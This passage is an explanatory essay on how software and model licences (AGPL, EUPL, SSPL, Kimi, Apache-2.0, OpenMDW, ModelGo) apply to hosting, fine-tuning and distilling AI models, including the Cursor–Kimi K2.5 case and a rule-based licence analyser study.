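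The company wants to keep its server program private, so it has to say that the weights are a separate work, which also helps it argue that the weights have no interface. The university can get the weights without the server program only if a work can "support" interaction through somebody else's software. A web application behind a general-purpose web server does this, so the university's position is coherent, even if it is the less likely reading for a file of numbers.

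#### What the offer would involve

If section 13 does apply, the company must offer the source code to everyone who uses its modified version remotely. A website can do this with a "Source" link, as the licence's closing advice suggests. A programming interface has no page for a link, so the company would need to put the offer in its documentation or in each response. If a customer's app calls the interface in the background, the people using that app may never see either. The licence covers "all users" but does not explain how to handle this case.

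The larger problem for the company in (b) is that, if the weights count as source, it has to let every customer download the model it is charging them to use. One customer could put the file on Hugging Face, and a competitor could offer identical translations the next day. An online shop that publishes its modified code loses less, because it still has its customers' accounts, its stock and its brand. AGPL-3.0 is therefore much more demanding for a model than for a web application, if it applies at all, and a well-advised company would use an adapter or choose a different model.

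If the company averages an AGPL model with a GPL-3.0 model and hosts the result, each licence continues to govern its own part, but the merged file has no separate parts because every number in it comes from both models. Section 13 of the AGPL avoids most of this difficulty by requiring the source of the incorporated GPL work as well. The GPL model's publisher therefore benefits from a network clause it did not choose, though the same doubt remains about whether weights support interaction.

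### Licences with broader triggers

Drafters have written other network clauses that do not depend on modification or on an interface. The American lawyer Lawrence Rosen wrote the Open Software License (OSL-3.0), which dates from 2005. The European Commission maintains the European Union Public Licence (EUPL-1.2), whose current version dates from 2017. MongoDB, a database company, published the Server Side Public License (SSPL) in 2018. They would treat the two hosted examples as follows, again assuming that the university has rights in the weights:

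| Licence | What triggers the duty | Hosting the unchanged model (a) | Hosting a fine-tuned model (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGPL-3.0 | Modifying the work, if the modified version supports remote interaction | No duty | Offer users the source, if weights support interaction |
| OSL-3.0 | "External deployment": letting anyone else use the work, including over a network | Treat hosting as distribution of the original | License the new version under OSL-3.0 and supply its source |
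| EUPL-1.2 | Giving others copies or access to the work's essential functionalities | Point users to the original source | License the new version under the EUPL and supply its source |
| SSPL | Offering the work's functionality to third parties as a service | Publish the source of the entire service | Publish the source of the entire service |

The EUPL's trigger, giving others access to a work's essential functionality, fits a model best. A translation model's essential functionality is translating, and the company gives its customers access to that whichever program handles the connection. The EUPL's definition of source code fits less well, because it requires a human-readable form and nobody can read a file of weights.

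A company may also be able to avoid the EUPL's network clause by merging models. The EUPL allows a work based partly on EUPL material and partly on material under a listed compatible licence to be distributed under that other licence. GPL-3.0 is on the list and has no network clause. A company could therefore merge the university's model with a GPL model, call the result a GPL work and host it without giving users the source. Merging two programs usually takes substantial engineering, but averaging the weights of two models with the same architecture takes minutes. The university would answer that the GPL's terms prevail over the EUPL's only where the two conflict, and that nothing in GPL-3.0 forbids giving source to remote users, so the network clause still applies.

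OSL-3.0 is almost as broad, because its definition covers any use of the work by outsiders. Its close relative, the Academic Free License (AFL-3.0), has the same trigger but no copyleft, so a host mostly has to keep notices. Duan and colleagues checked 16 open-source licences and listed four as having rules on remote access: AGPL-3.0, OSL-3.0, AFL-3.0 and Artistic-2.0. They did not list GPL-3.0, although it does have a rule, which is that remote access carries no obligations.

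MongoDB wrote the SSPL because it thought cloud companies were selling its database as a service without contributing enough in return. It took AGPL-3.0 and replaced section 13. Under the new section, anyone who offers the program as a service must publish the source of everything used to run that service, including the software for monitoring, backup and storage. MongoDB submitted the licence to the OSI in 2018 and withdrew it in March 2019 after reviewers objected. In 2021, when another company adopted the SSPL, the OSI stated that it is not an open-source licence.

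The OSI objected to the SSPL because it imposed a duty that extended to unrelated programs and that hardly any service provider could meet. It did not object to network clauses as such, having already approved AGPL-3.0, OSL-3.0 and the EUPL. A model host would find the duty particularly difficult to meet, because most large models run on Nvidia processors. These need Nvidia's proprietary software, and a host cannot publish source code it doesn't have. For a model, the SSPL comes close to a ban on hosting by anyone except the copyright holder, who can sell exemptions.

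### The Kimi licences

Moonshot AI has asked hosts of its Kimi models for credit, and later for a commercial agreement, but never for source. The *Modified MIT License* (2025), which it used for Kimi K2, adds one condition to the MIT licence. If a commercial product or service uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display "Kimi K2". The version for the next model, quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, changes only the displayed name.

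The condition applies to use in a product, whether or not customers receive a copy of the model, and it also covers derivative works. It exempts small companies, which simplifies matters for most users but takes the licence outside the OSI's definition of open source, because it treats some commercial users differently from others. The licence from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar condition without that exemption. Anyone who makes available a product or service that uses the MiniMax model must display "Built with MiniMax AI" on the interface, a related website or the documentation.

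Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is more restrictive than K2's. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets them exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. The licence also has a display condition like K2's, with the same thresholds.

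The revenue test counts everything the corporate group earns, not just what it earns from hosting K3. A group over the limit needs an agreement for "any commercial purpose", so a cloud company over the limit would need one even to add K3 to an online shop it owns. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

The university could borrow this definition, but it would not fit a translation service neatly. The definition excludes end-user products whose model is embedded in a specific feature, and a website with a text box looks like one. A programming interface that lets other companies send any text is probably included, even though the weights and the translations are identical. Small firms offering either one would owe the university nothing.

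Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds $20 million a year. Before K3, such a platform could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without contacting Moonshot. Requiring a contract lets Moonshot share in the revenue, but it also gives the US government something to regulate. It is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid downloading published weights, which might count as an exempt transfer of information, but a contract with a Chinese company is a transaction, which the government has established powers to block.

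Moonshot's conditions have a better legal basis against hosts than a term added to the GPL would have. Its licence grants permission to copy and use the model subject to those conditions, and it has no equivalent of section 9 of GPL-3.0, which lets people run a program without accepting the licence. A company that copies the weights to its servers and ignores a condition may therefore be copying without permission. This depends on the weights being protected by copyright. If they are not, Moonshot would be in no better position than the university.

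### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A version of example (b) became public in March 2026. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a model it presented as its own work. VentureBeat reported that a developer using the name Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier that contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Anysphere had built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5.

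Cursor confirmed within hours that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model, and Aman Sanger, one of its founders, said it had been a mistake not to name the base model. Lee Robinson, another executive, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. A copyleft licence would still have covered Composer 2, because Cursor made it by training Moonshot's weights further. But GPL-3.0 would have imposed no obligations on Cursor, because its customers received only the model's outputs.

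Anysphere, Cursor's developer, had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, or over $80 million a month, about four times the revenue threshold in the K2.5 licence. If the public licence governed Cursor's use of the model, its interface should have displayed "Kimi K2.5". VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor might not have been meeting the attribution requirement.

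Cursor may have been using the model on terms other than the published licence. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks supplied both the training platform and the servers. A copyright holder can agree to different terms with a particular user, but neither Moonshot nor Cursor has said whether this agreement waived the credit requirement. The later K3 licence settles the question for customers in Cursor's position by exempting use through certified partners.

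Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model can compare its weights with the original's, and close resemblance is strong evidence of where it came from. Cursor's customers had no weights to compare. Fynn noted that the previous version of Cursor's model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. If Cursor had not made that oversight and used a revealing file name, Moonshot might have had only the model's behaviour as evidence, unless it already knew. A university that published its model under AGPL-3.0 would face the same difficulty with every host that fine-tuned it, and would have no commercial partner to tell it who was using the model.

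Attention has since moved from Cursor's licence to the model's origin. Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026) reports that by November 2026, after the congressional committees had examined the company, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. Moonshot is still publishing weights, and released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

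## A rule-based test of licences on a model release

Working out by hand what a licence requires is slow when a model derives from several others, each with its own terms. Duan and colleagues wrote a program, MG Analyzer, that does part of this work, and used it to test how well common licences govern a published model. They first posted their study, *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, in December 2024 and published a revised version at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026. The study makes the most direct case that software licences suit models poorly, concluding that people can easily get around the GPL, the AGPL and Creative Commons licences.

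Two of the researchers had already built a simpler tool with Qinbin Li. In *ModelGo*, Duan, Li and He (2024) ran it on five example projects assembled from real models, datasets and programs. They knew of no earlier research on licence conflicts in machine learning. They were concerned that existing checkers handle only software, whereas a machine-learning project mixes components under very different terms. Some licences do not clearly let a developer sublicense the work, and others let the owner withdraw permission, which puts everything built on that component at risk.

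### How the analyser works

The user describes a project as a graph of works and actions. A work is a model, dataset or program, recorded with its form (such as weights, code or text) and its licence. An action takes one or more works and produces another. The 2026 version has nine actions, defined mainly by how much of the input remains in the output:

| Action | What the output contains | Terms it stands for |
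|---|---|---|
| Copy | Exactly the input | Copy, duplicate |
| Combine | The whole input, unchanged | Link, aggregate, collect, mixture of experts |
| Modify | A significant part of the input, in a form that can be reverted | Modify, fine-tune |
| Amalgamate | Parts of the input, in a form that cannot be reverted | Modify, remix, fusion |
| Train | The input's structure and at most a negligible part of its content | Alter, adapt, train |
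| Generate | No part of the input | Output, generate |
| Distill | No part of the input, but similar performance | Distil, transfer, extract |
| Embed | No part of the input, which a mapping converts into the output | Translate, transform |
| Publish | The input, perhaps in another form | Redistribute, display |

This is a sensible way to sort machine-learning activities, because copyright also depends on what a new work takes from an old one. But the table does not name adapters or quantisation, which make up 43% of the links between models on Hugging Face. An adapter shipped alone does not clearly fit any of the table's categories, because it contains none of the original weights but is neither a smaller imitation of the model nor generated text.

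The test represents each licence as a set of rules stating which actions and forms of work trigger a term, and the consequences. Duan and colleagues print a GPL-3.0 rule that applies when someone combines code with other code. The result is a derivative and must carry a compatible licence. Anyone who publishes it must include the licence, keep the notices, state the changes, disclose the source and add no terms that conflict with the GPL's freedoms. The rule restricts publication but not use.

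A rule about source code, read literally, would not apply to a file of weights. Duan and colleagues use what they call "fuzz form matching" to apply such rules to model weights and text collections too. They reason that the courts determine whether a software licence on a model is valid, and that a checker should flag every potential risk rather than give false reassurance.

Fuzz form matching therefore assumes that a software licence can bind users of weights, and that weights can count as source code. Both assumptions are contested, and any duty to disclose source that the analyser reports exists only if they hold. When the analyser reports no such duty, the result is stronger evidence of a gap, provided the rules are otherwise right, because even a very generous reading of the licence did not produce the duty.

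With the graph and the rules in place, the program goes through four steps:

1. It works out which works contain which. If a model includes another model, a permission needed to modify the whole is also needed for the part.
2. It chooses a licence for each new work. If several copyleft licences apply, it looks for one that all of them accept, and if there is none it picks one of them and records an error. If no licence dictates the choice, it assigns the Unlicense, which imposes no conditions.
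3. It checks whether the licences grant the rights that each action needs. Selling a work, for example, requires rights to redistribute it, sublicense it and use it commercially.
4. It reports problems as notices, warnings and errors. There are four kinds of notice, such as a reminder to include the licence text, eight kinds of warning, such as a duty to disclose source code, and ten kinds of error, such as a ban on commercial use.

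### The clarity scores

Duan and colleagues also graded 46 licences for clarity, with up to one point for each of four qualities:

- whether the licence defines the scope of its permission, for example whether the owner can revoke it;
- whether it says which copyright and patent rights it grants;
- whether its terms cover all the actions in the analyser's vocabulary;
- whether it addresses remote access, such as a hosted service.

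AGPL-3.0 scores 3.5 out of 4, GPL-3.0 and Apache-2.0 score 2.5, and MIT scores 1.5. The 16 software licences average 1.9, while the 12 licences for datasets and creative works average 2.4.

None of the software licences gets full marks for covering the actions. Fifteen get half a point, and the WTFPL, a very short licence that permits everything, gets zero. GPL-3.0 and MIT therefore score the same on this criterion, although GPL-3.0 has express rules on output, private modification and aggregates and MIT has none. The difference between their total scores comes entirely from the other three criteria.

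Four of the 16 licences get the point for remote access, including AGPL-3.0 but not GPL-3.0. Under the study's definition, a licence fails this criterion only if it has no definitions or rules about remote access. GPL-3.0 has such a rule, so it should get the point too. It would then score 3.5, the same as AGPL-3.0.

A separate score out of 10 measures how few restrictions a licence imposes. MIT gets 8.5, while GPL-3.0 and AGPL-3.0 both get 4.5, so the scale gives no weight to AGPL-3.0's network clause.

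The nine ModelGo licences, which Duan and colleagues drafted with a law firm, all score 4.0. This is weak evidence that they are better, because the same people chose the criteria and drafted the licences to address machine-learning activities and remote access. Duan also had a direct interest in the comparison, having submitted two of the licences to the OSI for approval in *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)*.

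A licence written for models can still score low. Llama 2's licence gets only 1.5, the same as MIT. OpenRAIL-M, the family of responsible-AI licences for models, also gets 4.0, so the scores are no reason to prefer the ModelGo licences to it. Duan and colleagues object instead that the OpenRAIL-M licences have nearly identical rules and cannot serve publishers with different needs.

### The experiment

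In the main test, a company combines model A with model B to make model C, and uses C to generate a body of text, D. It then either sells access to C as an online service or keeps C to itself and sells only D. Duan and colleagues ran this test with real models under various licences, always with fuzz form matching switched on.

In the first run, A was the Vietnamese language model PhoBERT, under AGPL-3.0, and B was the Chinese-language CKIP-Transformers, under GPL-3.0. The program assigned AGPL-3.0 to the combined model because both licences allow this. When the company sold the combined model as a service, the program gave two warnings to disclose source code. When the company sold only the generated text, the program gave no warnings and assigned the Unlicense to the text.

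The second run removed B, so the company hosted PhoBERT unchanged. The program gave no disclosure warning, because the network clause in AGPL-3.0 applies only to someone who modifies the licensed software. It did give two warnings about "non-standard licensing", its term for using a licence on a kind of work the licence was not written for. These warnings do not mean that the company has done anything wrong.

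The result for generated text is correct, since a translation or a summary contains nothing of the model. But other licences share this weakness. When the researchers ran the same test on MG-BY-OS, their own licence with a source-disclosure requirement, the program reported nothing for the text. A publisher who moved from AGPL-3.0 to MG-BY-OS still could not make a company that sells only text disclose anything.

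MG-BY-OS does better than AGPL-3.0 when a host runs an unchanged model, because MG-BY-OS triggers a disclosure warning and AGPL-3.0 does not. The practical gain is limited because PhoBERT's weights are already public, and a host that runs them unchanged has no improvement to share. Disclosure would tell customers which model they are paying for, which is useful to them and to a publisher who wants credit, but it would not make any new model public.

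The warning for the combined service is the least certain of the three results. The program treats "combine" as a single action, whether the two models run together as one neural network or a separate program sends Vietnamese text to one and Chinese text to the other. In the second arrangement neither model has changed, so the company could argue that the network clause does not apply. Even if the models form one neural network, the warning assumes that a file of weights supports remote interaction, and AGPL-3.0 does not make clear whether it does.

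Despite the study's title, none of the runs hosts a model under GPL-3.0 alone. Removing PhoBERT from the first run and keeping CKIP-Transformers would have tested that case. The licence's wording is enough to decide the case, but the experiment provides no evidence about it.

Another run used MPT-Chat and Command R+, two models whose Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use. The test produced errors for selling the combined model as a service but not for selling text it generates, so Duan and colleagues conclude that a company can avoid the ban by selling text. This is doubtful because the licences allow copying only for non-commercial purposes, and a company must copy a model to its servers before it can generate text to sell. GPL-3.0, by contrast, lets anyone run a program for any purpose.

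The Creative Commons run also shows that much depends on how the researchers translate legal terms into actions. MPT-Chat's licence requires adaptations to keep the same terms, yet the program assigned the combined model the Unlicense. This is probably because the vocabulary equates combining with making a "collection", which is not an adaptation under Creative Commons terms. When the models were under the GNU licences, the program treated the same action as making a derivative.

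### Whether a licensee can close a GPL model

The experiment covers only some of the routes behind the study's claim that a licensee can close a GPL model without breaking its terms. In the table, "yes" means that a company can keep its own work private without breaking the licence:

| What the company does | Run in the experiment? | GPL-3.0 | AGPL-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells only generated text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
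| Hosts the unchanged model | Under AGPL-3.0 only | Yes | Yes |
| Hosts a fine-tuned model | No | Yes | Depends on whether weights support remote interaction |
| Distils a new model from outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ships an adapter alone | No | Probably | Probably |
| Ships fine-tuned, merged or quantised weights | No | No, if copyright protects the weights | No, if copyright protects the weights |

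Under GPL-3.0, the claim is therefore true of hosting, generated text and distillation, and probably true of adapters.

If copyright covers weights, the claim fails when the company ships modified weights. The analyser's rules support this, since the printed GPL rule would have required the company in the first run to disclose the source if it had sold copies of the combined weights instead of access to them. If copyright does not cover weights, the claim holds here too, but only because the licence terms have no force, which better definitions alone would not fix.

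"Closing" a model can also mean different things. The university's original weights stay public in every case. A company that hosts them unchanged has closed nothing, and one that distils them has built a separate model. The complaint in the study's title best fits a company that fine-tunes a GPL-3.0 model and hosts the result, because it keeps an improved version of the university's own work private. The experiment did not include that case.

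### Breaking a licence and escaping it

In their 2025 position paper, *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan and colleagues make a different complaint, that reuse leads developers to break licences. In the slides for their conference talk, Duan and colleagues divide noncompliance into three types:

- mismatch, where someone publishes a model under a licence meant for software or creative works;
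- proliferation, where copyleft terms fail to pass correctly to later models;
- conflict, where the licences on a model's components are incompatible.

Mismatch does not belong on this list, because a university that puts its own model under Apache-2.0 has broken nobody's terms, however badly the licence fits. The other two types can be real violations, but they are a separate problem from the gaps in GPL-3.0. A developer who relabels a fine-tuned GPL model as MIT and uploads it breaks the licence if copyright covers the weights, while one who hosts the same model privately complies with it. Clearer definitions might help the first developer avoid a mistake, but only a new obligation would change what the second must do.

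The slides also list three objections to the position paper's argument: models may not be copyrightable, people need not follow terms they never agreed to, and distillation does not create a derivative work because a model's output is not part of the model. Duan and colleagues reply that violations can happen, spread to later models, and are hard to repair when nobody knows what a model was built from. This explains why violations would matter but does not answer the objections, which are about whether there is a violation at all. The objection about distillation is right for GPL-3.0, and the 2026 study's own definition of a distilled model, as one that contains no part of the original, supports it.

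### What the analyser cannot establish

The program applies its rules consistently, so if the researchers misread a licence term, it repeats the mistake in every project it checks. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, built a separate rule engine with almost 200 licence clauses. Comparing the two programs' results could expose some such errors.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which two researchers independently labelled 16 AI licences on 23 terms. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Duan and colleagues give no comparable figure for their rules. Even high agreement would not prove a reading correct, since two people can make the same mistake.

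The analyser also depends on an accurate description of how a model was made. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small language model from Hugging Face, and a fine-tuned version of it. The training data included a dataset of conversations generated by Llama 3.1. The program reported six notices and six warnings for the whole chain. One warning was that the use restrictions in Llama 3.1's licence apply to the conversations, although the documentation for the dataset and for SmolLM-360M-Instruct does not mention them.

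The researchers entered this history as text generation followed by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that some people could call it distillation and treat SmolLM-360M-Instruct as a derivative of Llama 3.1, while others would say Llama's licence does not apply because nobody used Llama itself in the training. The program cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies its rules to whichever description the user enters.

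Most public models lack the records needed for such a detailed description. When Duan and other researchers later checked 908,449 models on Hugging Face, they used eight simpler rules and left out distillation. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as heuristic indications of risk, not legal judgments. The same is true of the 2026 experiment, which traced the consequences of one group's reading of the licences and did not examine how any company behaves or how a court would rule.

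## Whether models need licences of their own

A publisher who only wants people to use a model needs much less from a licence than one who wants users to share their improvements. MIT and Apache-2.0 permit almost everything, so they can permit fine-tuning and hosting without naming either. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that it is "fairly straightforward" to apply the terms of permissive licences to models. If Fontana is right, the poor fit between software licences and models is mostly a problem for copyleft licences, and most publishers do not need a new licence.

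### MIT and Apache-2.0 applied to a model

If the university had released its translation model under Apache-2.0, the company could do any of the five things in the example and keep its own work private. Hosting the model, fine-tuned or not, would carry no obligations, because the licence's conditions apply only to people who distribute copies. If the company shipped fine-tuned weights in a phone app, it would have to include the licence text, keep the notices and mark the files it changed. It could sell an adapter or a distilled model without meeting those conditions. A court might disagree about the adapter, but the company would then only have to add some text to its product. Under GPL-3.0, the same ruling could force it to share the adapter.

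Apache-2.0 also avoids most of the argument over what counts as a model's source code. It defines "Source" form as the preferred form for making modifications and "Object" form as anything produced by mechanically transforming the source. A 4-bit file rounded from 16-bit weights fits the definition of object form quite well, but this matters little because the licence gives the same permissions for both forms. The main difference is that the duty to keep attribution notices applies to the source form of a derivative work. MIT does not distinguish between the two forms.

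A less obvious problem is that Apache-2.0 licenses a "work of authorship", and model weights may have no author. This is harmless for copyright, because if nobody owns copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. But a publisher might also hold a patent on an efficient way of running its model, and Apache-2.0 grants a patent licence only for "the Work". The publisher could argue that the weights are not a work, so the patent licence does not cover them. The wording does not rule out this argument, though a court would be reluctant to accept it from a publisher that had released the model under Apache-2.0 and invited the public to use it.

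The MIT licence does not mention patents. It lets people "use" and "sell" the software, which are also terms of patent law, so a court might find a patent licence in it. A publisher who wants to remove the doubt can choose Apache-2.0, an existing licence that grants patent rights explicitly, so no new licence is needed.

Neither licence mentions database rights. If the EU's database right covers weights, a university in Paris could release its model under Apache-2.0 and still hold a right to stop people from extracting a substantial part of it. The university would have trouble enforcing that right after publicly inviting everyone to copy the file. Still, the licence omits this permission, and a cautious company might want it in writing.

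Users lose even less when a licence does not mention outputs. A permissive licence that does not mention generated text places no conditions on it, and copyright in the weights would not normally extend to it. The publisher can lose credit when a company hosts the model, because a host distributes nothing and so does not have to credit anyone. Moonshot added its display condition to the MIT licence to deal with this. But requiring hosts to give credit is an additional restriction, and leaving it out makes MIT more permissive without making it unclear.

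Several large publishers have moved from custom licences to standard ones. TechTarget reports that DeepSeek's early models had a custom licence with use restrictions and that its more recent ones are under MIT. In *Output derivatives clause*, a discussion on the OSI's licence-review list, Duan (2025) notes that Qwen made a similar move to an OSI-approved licence. These developers could easily have paid lawyers to write a licence for models. They may have chosen MIT and Apache-2.0 because customers' lawyers would recognise the names, rather than because those licences fit models well. Any new licence would start without that recognition, which is a reason to prefer an old one.

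### Two licences written for models

Two recent projects have tried to write a permissive licence specifically for models. In one, Duan's group at the National University of Singapore drafted the ModelGo licences with the law firm Rajah & Tann. Duan (2025), *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)*, contains the texts of the two that Duan wants the OSI to approve. MG0 imposes no conditions on people who share the model, while MG-BY requires them to keep notices.

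The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, published the first version of the OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. When the foundation's Michael Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI, he explained that researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework had found it complicated to choose separate licences for their code, data and documentation (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*). They had asked for one licence that could cover the whole release.

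The main differences from Apache-2.0 are as follows:

| | Apache-2.0 | MG-BY-2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A "work of authorship" in source or object form | The weights, architecture, related code and documentation, but no datasets | Models and any related data, code and documentation supplied under the licence |
| Rights it grants | Copyright and patents | Copyright, patents, database rights and other intellectual property | Copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets |
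| Hosting | No conditions | Counts as distribution | No conditions |
| Duties when distributing | Licence text, notices, marks on changed files | Licence text, notices, dated statement of changes | Licence text and notices |
| Generated output | Not mentioned | Mentioned in the definitions and the limit on liability | Expressly free of restrictions |
| Distilled models | Not mentioned | Expressly not derivatives | No conditions if made from outputs |
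| Lawsuits that end the licence | A patent suit over the work ends the patent licence | A patent suit against the licensor ends the whole licence | A patent or copyright suit over the materials ends the whole licence |

The clearest improvement is that both new licences expressly grant database rights, so a company using a European model does not have to rely on the publisher's implied permission. OpenMDW's grant of trade-secret rights adds much less because, as Dolan pointed out, publishing material destroys its secrecy.

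OpenMDW's sentence on outputs also has some value, even though Apache-2.0 doesn't restrict outputs either. Many commercial providers restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs, and a company's lawyer may want to see that the university has not done the same. OpenMDW states this explicitly, while a lawyer reading Apache-2.0 has to know that outputs are unrestricted because the licence doesn't mention them.

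MG-BY is the only licence in the table that places any requirement on a host. In example (a), the company offers the university's unchanged model as a service, which counts as distribution under MG-BY. The company must therefore give its customers the licence text and keep the university's notices. It does not have to provide source code, but customers can find out which model they are paying for.

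The wording is less clear in example (b), where the company fine-tunes the model before hosting it. The definition of distribution expressly includes offering the "Licensed Materials" as a hosted service, but it doesn't mention derivative materials there. More general wording covers any method of making derivative materials available to a third party, which probably includes hosting, but the company could reply that it makes only translations available. MG-BY's drafters could have avoided this argument by including derivative materials in the wording on hosted services.

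MG0 counts hosting as distribution, but this has almost no effect because the licence sets no conditions for a host to meet. Duan's submission describes MG0 as able to "govern" remote access, but the definition only confirms that people may host the model. MG0 does restrict publicity. The company needs the university's written consent to refer to the university in advertising or marketing. Apache-2.0 also withholds trademark rights, but it allows customary use of a name to describe the work's origin.

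Under both MG-BY and OpenMDW, anyone who exercises any of the rights they grant, including the right simply to use the model, counts as accepting their terms. If copyright does not cover weights, this gives the publisher a better argument that a contract exists than GPL-3.0 would, at least against people who saw the terms. This hardly matters for OpenMDW, because its only requirement is to pass on a licence file and some notices.

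Dolan told TechTarget that a weights file is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. If that is correct, copyright law does not require the permission that OpenMDW gives for the weights. OpenMDW would still reassure users and give them a clear licence for the other files in the folder.

### How many publishers use them

Duan's December 2025 submission listed no projects using MG0 or MG-BY. OpenMDW has been more widely adopted. A post on the project's blog, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), counted 48 groups of model releases from 12 publishers by 31 August 2026. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them. The other publishers include the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside.

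The project made this count itself, but its method was fairly strict. It required evidence that the weights themselves were under OpenMDW, and did not count other people's copies or quantised versions as separate releases. It also found that Hugging Face labels can hide adoption, because labels on models from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, sometimes named a different licence from the one in the model's folder. The total is therefore not directly comparable with counts of Apache-2.0 labels on Hugging Face, which include many copies and variants, but OpenMDW is still very rare.

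A standard model licence can help most when it replaces a publisher's own terms, as it did when NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW. Every customer's lawyers had to read NVIDIA's previous terms. OpenMDW is shorter, and other publishers also use it. A publisher already using Apache-2.0 would gain much less. Fontana told TechTarget that there was no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache-2.0, and knew of no Red Hat project that planned to use it.

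An August 2026 proposal would instead reword Apache-2.0 for models. This could correct the references to works of authorship and add the missing database rights while keeping terms that lawyers already know. It would also create another licence, since models already published would keep their existing terms. Companies would have to check the reworded version for unexpected effects, a check they avoid by choosing the unmodified Apache-2.0.

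### The OSI's review of ModelGo

Duan first submitted the ModelGo licences to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in February 2025. The OSI described ModelGo in its board minutes as the first "serious" open-source AI licence it had received. Most of the objections concerned ordinary legal drafting, but the longest arguments were about the parts Duan had written specifically for models.

McCoy Smith, a lawyer who later handled the submission for the OSI's licensing committee, objected to the draft's grant of rights. In Smith (2025), *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*, he listed five acts that US patent law reserves to a patent owner: making, using, selling, offering for sale and importing. The draft named only use, so a patent owner could have argued that it had kept the right to stop people from selling the model. The December 2025 texts name all five acts.

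Pamela Chestek, another open-source lawyer, found an accidental copyleft term in the drafts, which barred people from changing the licence "as applied to" the licensed materials or to derivatives. Chestek (2025), *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*, warned that this suggested a fine-tuned model had to stay under the ModelGo licence, even though MG0 and MG-BY were meant to let people choose their own terms. Duan's later texts leave out the reference to derivatives. New licences carry the risk of such mistakes, and a publisher who adopted the permissive version could have unintentionally imposed copyleft on everyone who fine-tuned the model.

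#### Distilled models

The drafts also treated a distilled model as a derivative if its developer had made it to behave like the original. MG0 would have required nothing of that developer, MG-BY would have required them to include the licence text and notices, and the copyleft version would have required them to release the distilled model on the same terms.

Josh Berkus, an OSI board member, asked the licence-review list whether a licence clause that set conditions on distillation without banning it was compatible with the Open Source Definition. He also asked whether the clause had any effect under copyright law, and whether it violated the freedom to run a program for any purpose or the rule against restricting other software.

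The clause conflicts with the rule against restricting other software. A model distilled only from another model's outputs is a separate work under copyright law, so a licence that sets the terms for releasing it restricts other software.

Duan agreed to remove distillation from the definition of derivatives. In *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0* (2025), he accepted that an open-source licence was the wrong place to address distillation and said that MG0 and MG-BY were meant for people who wanted nothing in return. The texts he submitted in December expressly exclude models made through distillation or synthetic data from the definition.

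The correction was sensible, but it weakens the case for a new licence. Duan's submission still criticises software licences for leaving distillation outside the model owner's control, and the ModelGo licences now do the same. MG-BY restricts a developer who distils the university's model no more than Apache-2.0 or GPL-3.0 would.

#### Mentioning outputs

Chestek also objected to the licences' references to output. By December 2025 these had little practical purpose beyond limiting the publisher's liability. She argued that any mention of output might imply that the licence had not granted the rights needed to create it. She thought the limit on liability would achieve little, since it could bind the person using the model but not a third party whose copyright the output infringed.

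The final texts give her argument some support, because they define distribution to include making output available but don't mention output when they grant rights to distribute the licensed and derivative materials. However, the licences also grant the right to use the model, and using a translation model means producing translations. A court would therefore be very unlikely to find that the university had allowed people to run its model but not to keep the results.

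Duan (2026), replying on the same thread on 26 May, defended the wording by arguing that AI agents now write code and run it automatically, so the output itself can do damage. That is a fair reason for a publisher to want protection. A licence can avoid the problem Chestek raised by stating that it imposes no restrictions on output, as OpenMDW does. Chestek did not consider her objection serious enough to reject ModelGo.

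#### A decision still pending

The Open Source Initiative was still discussing the licences in January 2026. Duan asked in May which concerns remained, and wrote again in July that the group needed an answer, "whether the final outcome is approval or rejection". Smith (2026) replied in late August that the repeated revisions had partly caused the delay, and that both licences were on the agenda for the board's meeting on 24 September. By then the review had lasted 18 months.

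### OpenMDW and copyright lawsuits

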